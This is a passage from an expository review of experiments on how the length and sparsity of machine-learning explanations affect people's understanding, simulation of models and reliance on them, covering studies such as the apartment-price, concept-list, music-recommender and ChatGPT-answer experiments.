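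Many explanations are charts, which don't have lines or rules to count. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, counted visual chunks instead. For sparse linear models, they drew each feature's weight as a "lollipop", a short line ending in a dot. They also used generalized additive models, which replace each weight with a curve, so a feature can raise the prediction over part of its range and lower it elsewhere. A curve has one more chunk than it has turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks.

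To find out how much effort each part takes, the researchers asked 305 people each to study and memorise one of 27 versions of a chart about house prices, with 4, 8 or 12 features. They then estimated how much each part contributed to the logarithm of the reading time. A straight line on its own graph contributed about 1.8 times as much as one chunk of a curve, and more than a lollipop. People apparently read several sections of a curve together. A plain count of features would treat a lollipop, a straight line and a winding curve as equal, although they took different amounts of time to read. Even the refined count, together with age and how well people remembered the chart, accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time.

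In the main study, 398 people each saw one of three charts: lollipops only, a full set of curves, or a hybrid that kept the most informative curves and simplified or dropped the rest. They studied the chart knowing that it would disappear, then tried to redraw it from memory. They then saw the chart again and answered questions about how much a price would change if one feature went from one value to another.

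People read the lollipop chart and the hybrid faster than the full curves, and remembered them better. But when they answered the what-if questions with the chart in front of them, those with the full curves came closest to their model's answers, followed by those with the hybrid and then those with only lollipops. One participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math" with the multipliers. With a curve, a person can find the two values on the graph and read off the difference.

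This result complicates the argument that sparse models let people easily work out what would happen if an input changed. A sparse model may still make this easy if its format is convenient. The lender's points table from earlier needs only addition, so an officer can see at once that a smaller loan removes two points. In the COGAM study, the chart that people could read and remember most easily was not the best one for working out changes. But the study changed the format and the amount of detail together, so it doesn't show that having fewer features caused the errors. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only about one in five of those who attempted the main study passed the entry test.

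### When people have to check every part

In a weighted list of concepts, unlike a decision set, every item can affect the answer. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied such lists as explanations for programs that classify images, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. One explanation, for "bedroom," adds 4.2 to the score if the picture contains a bed and subtracts 1.5 if it contains a coffee table. The list has 37 concepts, ending with spotlights and flowers. To use it, a person has to look for each concept in the picture and add up the weights of the ones they find.

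The researchers tested 125 people. Participants recognised an average of 71.7% of the concepts in each image when given 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when given 32. Unlike in the experiments with aliens, longer explanations led to more mistakes. Participants couldn't skip to the relevant rule and ignore the rest, and every concept they missed could make their total wrong. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, although existing methods often use hundreds or thousands.

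The preferred limit of 32 concepts is well above Miller's seven, but it doesn't mean that people can use that many well. Even with 8 concepts, people predicted the model's output correctly only 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead. Individual scores varied widely in both groups, and Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the concepts offered little or no advantage. A list of 8 concepts is easier to check than a list of 32, but people may still not learn enough from it to predict what the model will do.

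### Explanations of the same size

If only size mattered, two explanations with the same number of parts would be equally easy to follow. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with packing problems, in which a computer tries to fit as much as possible into bins using items of different sizes. Participants saw two solutions with the same bins, the same items to choose from and the same total packed, and said which was easier to understand.

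The analysis covered 73 people, who made 1,668 choices. They tended to prefer solutions with three properties:

- The display listed the bins and items in order of size.
- The solution resembled the result of a simple method that fills the largest bin first, always with the largest item that fits.
- The contents of each bin were simple, which usually meant few items and a bin that was nearly full or nearly empty.

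Order had the largest effect. When one solution was more disordered than the other by one standard deviation, the odds of people choosing it were 31% lower. The same difference lowered the odds by 27% for departing from the simple method and by 21% for complicated bins. Together, these properties and a control for layout explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices. The study also measured which solutions people preferred, not whether they could use them, so some participants may just have liked the tidier picture. It is useful here mainly because it shows that explanations with nearly the same number of parts can differ in how difficult they seem.

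In a study of decision trees by Piltaver and colleagues, participants preferred a diagram to the same tree in plain text by a wider margin than they preferred 4 leaves to 10. They also preferred trees with meaningful names to trees with meaningless ones. When they checked a statement against a tree, a negative statement slowed them down more than greater depth or extra leaves did. A lender could sort its rules, use familiar terms and replace "not without a mortgage" with "has a mortgage" without changing the model's sparsity or accuracy.

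### Which kinds of sparsity help

The strongest evidence is for limiting the number of steps a person needs to reach an answer. In a tree, this means a short path for the given case, and in a decision set, it means few definitions to look up. When every part affects the answer, as in a weighted list of concepts, keeping the whole list short matters for the same reason. In the apartment-price experiments of Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people were also worse at simulating a longer model.

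The total number of rules or leaves matters more to someone who needs to understand the whole model, such as an auditor looking for unusual cases. For someone checking a single case, the other rules mostly add search time. There is less reason to minimise repetition, although algorithms for learning decision sets often penalise overlap between rules. In the 2018 study, each repetition added just over two seconds to response times, and the 2019 study found no significant delay.

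None of these experiments found a safe limit at seven parts. Lage and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 10 lines, so they could not have seen whether performance changed suddenly between 6 and 8. Their regressions also assumed that every extra line has the same effect. The results support the view that explanations get gradually harder to follow as they grow within the sizes tested, but provide little evidence about a model with a hundred rules.

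An algorithm that only minimises the number of leaves can therefore miss an easy way to make a tree quicker to follow. Removing a rare branch from the bottom makes the tree sparser but saves no steps for most applicants. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top, which shortens the path for most applicants even if the tree keeps every leaf.

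## Do simpler models lead people to better decisions?

Simulatability, the ability to work out what a model will output, does not necessarily help people decide when to follow the model and when to override it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a model reaches its answers helps people judge when to believe them, in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 participants. People who saw the workings of a small model were much better at predicting its output, but they did not make better use of it. In three of the experiments, seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting its largest errors.

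### Guessing the price of an apartment

The participants, all recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, used a linear model to help them estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some people saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with all eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights.

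The visible two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, this gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model looked rather than from its predictions.

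In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group had no model. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
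|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column of figures is good evidence for sparsity. When the weights were visible, people's errors in simulating the two-feature model were about half as large as with the eight-feature model. Seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them, and people who saw all eight did worse than people who saw none.

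The advantage did not carry over to decisions. The researchers had expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but the gaps between people's estimates and the model's, $155,000 and $151,000, were not significantly different. People would have done better by following the model, whose average error on these apartments was less than $180,000, well below that of any group. People made much smaller errors with any model than with none, but which version they saw changed those errors by at most $16,000, on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

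People said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they relied on the two equally. In the second experiment, 750 people saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. The difference in confidence did not reappear, but the other main results did. The average error in guessing the model's prediction was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others.

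### A third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment

The model priced the last two apartments in each test badly. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented the other, a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

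People who could see the model's weights corrected its mistake less than people who could not. The researchers had expected visible weights to help, because the weight for bathrooms, which caused the mistake, was on the screen. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights gave estimates about $125,000 higher on average, and so stayed closer to the model's inflated figure. The effect appeared again in the second experiment. For the real apartment, people with visible weights also made larger errors than people with hidden ones, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

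Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. People who could simulate the two-feature model guessed correctly that it would give a very high price, and their guess was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see how the model worked wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure, which may have pulled their own estimates down towards a more sensible price. If so, the ability to simulate the model did harm, because it led people to think of the model's mistaken price before they had thought about the apartment.

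The other suggested cause is distraction. With the weights on display, people may have paid less attention to the apartment and missed its strange combination of rooms. The researchers call this information overload, by which they mean competition for attention on a screen. They distinguish it from overloaded working memory, the problem that people cite Miller to explain.

### When the harm disappeared

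In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to measure reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature one, again not a significant difference. But this time, people who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. They had already looked at each apartment without a model to distract them, and when they made their final estimate, the screen showed their own first estimate instead of a guess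 about the model.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so that guess could no longer act as an anchor. It used only the two-feature model. For the oddly shaped apartments, half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These were their average estimates:

| Apartment | Warning | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
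|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people did worse with visible weights even though nobody had guessed the model's prediction first, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant for either apartment. This fits the idea that people with visible weights had been overlooking the odd layout, but doesn't quite prove it, because the warning both pointed out the layout and asked people to take it into account. The researchers did not record what people looked at or ask them to explain their reasoning.

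The visible model in this experiment consisted of two weights and a constant. It was about as sparse as a useful model can be, and within even Cowan's limit of four items, yet seeing it still made people worse at spotting a bad prediction. A smaller model would hardly have solved the problem. Asking people for their own estimate first, or telling them that a case was unusual, helped more.

### Why the study is no argument for longer displays

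In the first experiment, the visible eight-feature model did worst on all three measures: people were worst at simulating it, followed it least when following it would have helped, and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The second experiment showed the same pattern. These results favour sparsity when the weights are visible, although sceptics of sparsity sometimes cite the experiments. If a lender has decided to show its officers the weights, this is a reason to show two instead of eight.

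That reason is weaker for decisions than for simulation. The researchers singled out the visible eight-feature model only after seeing the results, and the loss of accuracy was small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment and 3% in the second. The eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which seems to imply that an extra room makes an apartment cheaper. This was a statistical side effect of counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately, but participants may have thought it was a mistake. Some of the model's poor results may therefore be due to that one weight rather than the number of weights.

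Sparse models are prone to what psychologists call the broken leg problem. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction. The fewer facts a model uses, the more often its user will know something relevant that it leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list real examples, including a model that predicts hospital readmission from seven yes-or-no facts, while the doctor has the patient's full medical record. A doctor using such a model has to notice the exceptions, and people were worse at this when they could see the model's weights.

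Visible weights are more useful to someone who is looking for faults. The researchers found the badly priced apartments by seeing from the weights that the model overvalued an extra bathroom. An auditor could check a lender's model in the same way. The participants had the same information, but they were asked to price one apartment after another and had no particular reason to question the formula.

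In a small pilot study for the third experiment, people saw the model after each estimate instead of after all twelve. Those with the visible two-feature model soon began making first estimates close to its predictions, apparently because they had learned its weights. This suggests another benefit of simple models, since a doctor, for example, may have to use a rule from memory. But a person who learns a rule this way presumably learns its mistakes too, such as the idea that a third bathroom is always worth $350,000.

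### Choosing between two models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose ten times between two models that predicted the nightly price of an Airbnb listing. Each time, participants saw both predictions for one listing, how far each was from the true price, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. They then picked the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better.

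Dinu and colleagues kept the models the same, varied the length of the charts from 1 feature to 19, and found no evidence that length affected people's ability to choose the better model. The estimated effect was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each additional feature, as the formula suggests, the interval does not rule out a sizeable difference between a chart with 1 feature and a chart with 19.

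Explanation length also had little chance to affect decisions in this task. Depending on the kind of explanation, people chose correctly 51% to 62% of the time, compared with 55% for a control group whose charts showed random numbers. Some pairs of models were almost equally good. One pair had accuracy scores of 0.448 and 0.440, a difference that nobody could be expected to see in a bar chart. People did best, at 70%, when the gap between the two models was largest, but people shown random charts still chose correctly 60% of the time in that case. They may have picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which was the right choice six times out of ten.

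A sparser chart, with 5 features instead of 19, is quicker to read, but if the full chart lacks the information needed to tell a good model from a bad one, the sparser chart will lack it too. Dinu and colleagues also question whether simulatability is a good stand-in for interpretability in general, because small models' advantage in the apartment experiments did not appear when people had a different task.

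### The same model written in two ways

The lender could rewrite its points table from earlier as a rule that gives the same answer for every applicant:

high risk if (the loan is over $10,000) or (the applicant rents and left education after high school)

Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by "and". Both forms use the same three facts.

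In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman (2024) compared these two forms of one model in a controlled experiment. People who saw the model as a score relied on it more and made costlier errors than people who saw it as rules. The researchers then made the score look more complicated by using fractional weights, as if the lender awarded 1.3 and 2.6 points instead of 1 and 2. With this version, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

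This result counts against the idea that a simpler appearance leads to better decisions. People relied most on the tidy whole-number score and made their most serious mistakes with it. One possible reason is that they could add the round numbers easily and accepted the total, whereas rules or decimals made them slow down. However, the experiment tested only one model, so it doesn't show that rules are generally safer than scores.

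*On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), a closely related paper by the same researchers, compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with a black box. It accounted for people's prior beliefs and calculated how much it would have been rational to rely on the model. Interpretable models could lead to over-reliance, and the amount varied between models that most researchers would consider equally interpretable. Many scoring systems for doctors and courts use small whole numbers because they are easy to apply. That remains a good reason, but a lender that chooses a score for its ease of use should also check what its officers do when the score is wrong.

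### Easy explanations that people read too much into

An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in Britain four kinds of explanation for models that classed patients as at high or low risk of a disease. The full models had at most seven features, a limit the researchers justified by citing Miller. Each explanation was sound and came from either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the lender's model does.

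- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much each feature matters to the model overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one patient's result would change with two features, such as blood glucose and body mass index, if everything else stayed the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving new values for two features that would have changed the result to low risk.
- **The model itself:** the equation and its weights, or the whole tree.

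For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, only one of which the explanation settled. For example, the map shows what happens when glucose and body mass index change, but not whether they are the two most important of the seven features. Someone who concludes that they are has treated an incomplete explanation as complete.

People were best at understanding what an explanation showed when they had the map (85% correct), followed by the bar chart (68%), the counterfactual (53%) and the model itself (50%). But they were poor at recognising what an explanation did not show. Only 39% did so for the counterfactual, little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and significantly fewer did so for each of the other three. The two scores were furthest apart for the map and the bar chart.

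Confidence made this worse. People who correctly interpreted what an explanation showed were more confident than those who got it wrong, but people who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. An officer who makes this mistake is unlikely to ask for more information, because she believes she already has it.

The study varied the kind of explanation, not its length, but two of its results bear on sparsity. The map and the counterfactual each dealt with two features, yet people understood the map far better and were more likely to read too much into it, so the number of features did not determine either outcome. People also recognised the limits of explanations less often for the decision tree, which used three features, than for the regression, which used seven. This is the opposite of what one would expect if smaller models protected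 people from misreading, although the two models also differed in form.

Xuan and colleagues measured comprehension, not decisions, so they don't show that the misreadings led anyone to act wrongly. But a patient who wrongly concludes that glucose and weight matter most may ignore a more important risk. A short explanation makes such misreadings more likely because it covers less of the model. One remedy is to add a line stating what the explanation leaves out, which makes it slightly longer and less sparse but harder to misuse.

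### Whether people check the answer

Experts have these problems too. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) describe a pre-registered experiment with 119 people who worked with machine learning. Participants who had interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Judged by response time, a usual measure, the tools would have seemed to help.

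Explanations that are easy to read may also help people catch a system's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and they found situations in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to engage with explanations that are easy to take in, and then to use them to check the system's output. In its own results, however, explanations that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

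A short explanation can therefore help a loan officer decide well if it contains something she can check. If the explanation is "High risk because the loan is over $10,000", she can look at the application and find that someone typed an extra zero. But she can't learn from it that the applicant has already arranged to repay half the loan next month, and she may never find out if the explanation is so clear that she stops reading the file.

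## Have longer explanations made people more accurate?

If a model uses many factors, a short explanation has to leave some out, and those may have determined the output. Longer explanations could therefore plausibly make people more accurate. There is little experimental evidence for this, because few researchers have lengthened an explanation and then checked people's answers against the correct ones.

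### Two reasons for approval and a refusal

Suppose the lender replaces its points table with a score that adds or subtracts points for each of six facts, and approves anyone whose total is zero or more. One applicant gains 4 points for her income and 3 for her years in the same job. She loses 2 points each for renting, a short credit history, a missed payment and the size of the loan. Her total is 7 − 8 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

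An explanation that gives only the two largest reasons lists her income and her job. Both entries are true of the model, and both favour approval, so an officer who tried to work out the decision from them would get it wrong. Adding more reasons in order of size doesn't correct this until the list is complete:

| Reasons shown, largest first | Their total | Decision they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7 | Approve |
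| 3 | +5 | Approve |
| 4 | +3 | Approve |
| 5 | +1 | Approve |
| 6 | −1 | Refuse |

The shorter lists are sound but incomplete. The officer could understand them fully and still make the mistake, because they leave out information she needs.

The reasons left out of a shortened list can't reverse the decision if their combined size is smaller than the total of the reasons shown, ignoring that total's sign. Here the two largest reasons total 7 and the other four have a combined size of 8. If each deduction had been 1 point instead of 2, the other four would have had a combined size of 4, and the two-reason list would have pointed to the right decision. Longer explanations should therefore help most when a model's decisions depend on many small reasons, and very little when a few reasons dominate.

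The lender has other remedies besides a full list. One extra line, "four smaller reasons subtract 8 points", would show why it refused the loan. The applicant may need even less. Removing any one deduction would raise her total to +1, so by Sun and colleagues' measure of decision sparsity, a single change is enough. Knowing that change tells her how to get the loan, although the officer couldn't reconstruct the score from it. If a model with only three reasons predicts as well, the lender could also switch to it, and a short explanation could then include every reason. Sparse models therefore largely avoid the problem of omitted reasons, which arises when short explanations are given for large models.

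### Four explanations of a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately to see how each affects people's understanding. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. Each named five music artists. A program then searched the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found 15 people with similar tastes, and used their favourites to choose 20 more artists. To pick songs by these artists, it trained 100 decision trees on features such as tempo, energy and loudness, and combined their votes. Participants listened to up to eight of the songs and told a researcher why they thought the program had recommended each one.

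They had explanations on paper to help them. The researchers varied soundness by changing the account of how the program picked songs. The most sound version showed a sample of the real trees, the medium version showed a single tree that imitated their combined output, and the least sound version showed a tree that tested only one feature. The researchers varied completeness by changing how much they disclosed about the rest of the system. The least complete version showed 5 of the 15 similar listeners. The medium version showed 10 and added the program's confidence in each song. The most complete version showed all 15, the confidence and a flow chart of the whole process. Everyone received a full list of the song features the program could use.

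The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the program from the number of correct ones, then converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, naming a feature that the program used counted as correct, and naming one that it didn't use counted as incorrect.

| Soundness | Completeness | People | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
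| High | High | 4 | Three of the four highest scores |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | 4 | Among the lowest scores |

Kulesza and colleagues found that the people with the fullest explanations were the only ones who correctly described how the program picked songs. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. People with highly complete explanations also named more of the features that the program really used (an average of 5.5, compared with 4.3 for everyone else) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6, compared with 6.3).

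The clearest test of extra length compares the two groups that saw the real trees, because they differed only in how much else they saw. The group that saw more did far better. But each group had only four people, so one or two participants with an unusual interest in music or computers could have produced much of the difference. The researchers called the study qualitative and did not present it as a statistical test.

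The scoring also complicates the result for the medium group, which had seen a single tree. Participants lost a point for saying that the program followed a single path through one tree. The penalty was fair because that answer was wrong, but the group's low scores may be due to the inaccuracy of its explanations rather than their length.

More material did not always help. Only two people mentioned the program's confidence, once each. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. Every participant at some point assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they could see the full list of features.

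The researchers also warn against oversimplification. People whose explanations showed only one feature reported more mental demand and trusted the explanations less. One of them, who kept seeing loudness as the reason, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". This group gave the three lowest ratings for how accurate and complete the explanations were. They were right about the accuracy but wrong about the completeness. But the group also gave the best ratings for benefits against costs, even though that score counted mental demand as a cost. The group had only four people, so neither finding is secure.

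"Oversimplified" here means inaccurate rather than short, because this group also had the flow chart and all 15 similar listeners. The result is a reason not to describe a complicated model as if it were simple. It doesn't show that people would distrust an explanation of a model that really did use one feature.

### A larger test with a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested fuller explanations on 124 people. They watched a program that had learned a simple strategy game by trial and error. Before seeing any explanation of each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the program would attack. One group received heat maps showing which objects most affected the program's estimates. Another received bar charts that divided the program's expected score into parts, such as damage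 to enemies and damage to its own side. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither. At the end, everyone described how the program worked.

People with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people with neither, but the researchers found no significant difference for either explanation alone. This doesn't show that two explanations are better than one, which would require comparing those groups directly. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen heat maps with everyone who had not, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The bar charts had a clearer effect. Eight people noticed that the program gave too much weight to penalties for hitting its own side, and all eight had seen the charts.

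More explanation helped people describe the program, but sometimes made it harder for them to predict what it would do. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both tried to combine several considerations and chose the wrong target. Time may have been part of the problem, because participants had eight minutes for most decisions and the group with both explanations had the most to read.

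### Adding an explanation or lengthening one

Many studies that seem to be about length compare an explanation with no explanation. They can show whether having an explanation helps people, but not whether twelve reasons help more than four. Even on the simpler question, the results for language models differ. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised accuracy on law-school admission questions from 48.5% to 72.5%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased reliance but not average accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

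A second study by Todd Kulesza's group belongs in this category, although its results can look like evidence for longer explanations. For *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built an email-like program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. The 77 participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. For 37 participants, the only way to do this was to file messages in the right folder, which gave the program more examples to learn from. The other 40 could also see which words had led to each prediction and how the sizes of the folders had affected it, and they could correct the program by adding words, removing them or changing their importance.

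| Average result | With explanations and word controls | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Classifier's score using selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier's score using all words in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |

The classifier is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages it puts in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a category that it finds). When the classifier used only selected words, people who had explanations produced a better classifier than people who didn't, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. When the researchers let the classifier use every word, people without explanations produced the better one, because they had filed almost four times as many messages for it to learn from.

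The study doesn't show whether people benefited from seeing the words or from being able to change them, since the same group could do both. The test of understanding also favoured that group, because they could see a list of the important words as they answered. Most of their advantage came from words with no obvious link to either topic, on which they scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8. They scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the effect of folder size, although the explanations covered it.

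Kulesza and colleagues recommend that explanations be sound and complete, and add a third rule, "But Don't Overwhelm". They note that a developer could explain a model with 10,000 features by showing only the ten most important for each prediction, but the explanation would then be incomplete, as with the refused loan. They used a smaller model instead. Their classifier started with the ten most informative words, because using up to 50 had not improved its score in earlier tests. A short explanation could then cover everything the model used, which is close to Rudin's argument for sparse models.

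On average, participants added 34.5 words to the model and removed 8.2, which left about 36, or about five times Miller's seven. Their reported effort was not detectably higher than the other group's. But they had chosen most of the words themselves and could adjust them one at a time, so the result may not apply to a list that someone else has written.

### Fifteen answers from a language model

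In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a text affects how well people detect a mistake in it. They showed 24 professionals 15 answers that ChatGPT had generated for questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion without changing the analysis.

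They then sorted the answers into thirds by number of words. The table gives the estimated chance that a person judged an answer correctly, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| ChatGPT's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People usually accepted the wrong answers when these were short or long. They did better with medium-length ones, but random guessing would have been right half the time. They did almost no better with the longest answers than with the shortest, which counts against the idea that more text leads to more scrutiny.

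The medium group's advantage is also uncertain. Its interval overlaps with both of the others, and if the seven wrong answers were spread evenly across the three groups, each group had only two or three of them. The medium texts also dealt with different questions from the short and long ones, because Friedman and colleagues did not write the same answer at three lengths. The statistical analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few texts it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the question. The researchers had predicted that medium answers would do best, which counts in their favour, but they set the boundaries between short, medium and long afterwards, based on the texts they had.

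The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the longest was only about a paragraph. The results don't show how a page of reasons, or a list of 37 visual concepts, would affect people's accuracy.

The type of error also matters. The analysis was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so people could catch the mistake by noticing that the last line contradicted the rest. Some did, and one commented that "there is a switch at the end". In a real system, the reasons themselves may be wrong, as when the apartment model valued a third bathroom at $350,000. A longer explanation might then give people more to check or more plausible material to accept, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

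Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, chose the lengths of the explanations in advance. They gave 124 people either brief explanations (about 25 words on average) or detailed ones (about 54) of why a language model judged that a news article leaned left, right or neither. The odds that people changed their answer were about three times as high with the detailed version. People reasonably disagree about an article's political leaning, so the study measured influence rather than accuracy. The model also sometimes gave the same article different labels in the two versions.

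### Detail in small steps

Another possibility is that detail helps only when people can take it in gradually. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment on explanations of the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool. Each of the 32 participants saw either a summary or a detailed explanation, either all at once or in steps. They then wrote critiques of the system, and the researcher assessed the critiques for accuracy, specificity and whether they identified problems with the data.

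People who received the details in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as people who received a summary. People who received all the details at once did not write consistently better critiques than those who received a summary. This fits the earlier evidence that effort depends on how much a person has to process at one time. But the study had only 32 people across four conditions, and the published description gives no effect sizes, so the benefit could be large or slight.

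The direct evidence that lengthening an explanation improves accuracy comes mainly from three small studies, of the music recommender, the ChatGPT answers and the real-estate tool. They had 73 participants in total, and the ChatGPT study found almost no difference between its shortest and longest texts. The larger experiments had mixed results. More detail went with better answers about house-price charts, more mistakes with lists of visual concepts, and no clear change with the rules about aliens.

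### A shorter answer to a narrower question

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested the opposite change by making explanations shorter. BDI agents are programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

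- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office has a coffee machine, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. The only relevant parts are then that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are. When full explanations had more than about ten parts, the contrastive versions were roughly the same size however long the full ones were.

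In the experiment with people, Winikoff analysed 104 responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants read about three situations for each system and received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Those with contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those with full ones. Median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. The contrastive group also thought they understood the system better in one of the six situations, and were more confident that it had acted correctly in two. In two other situations, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation.

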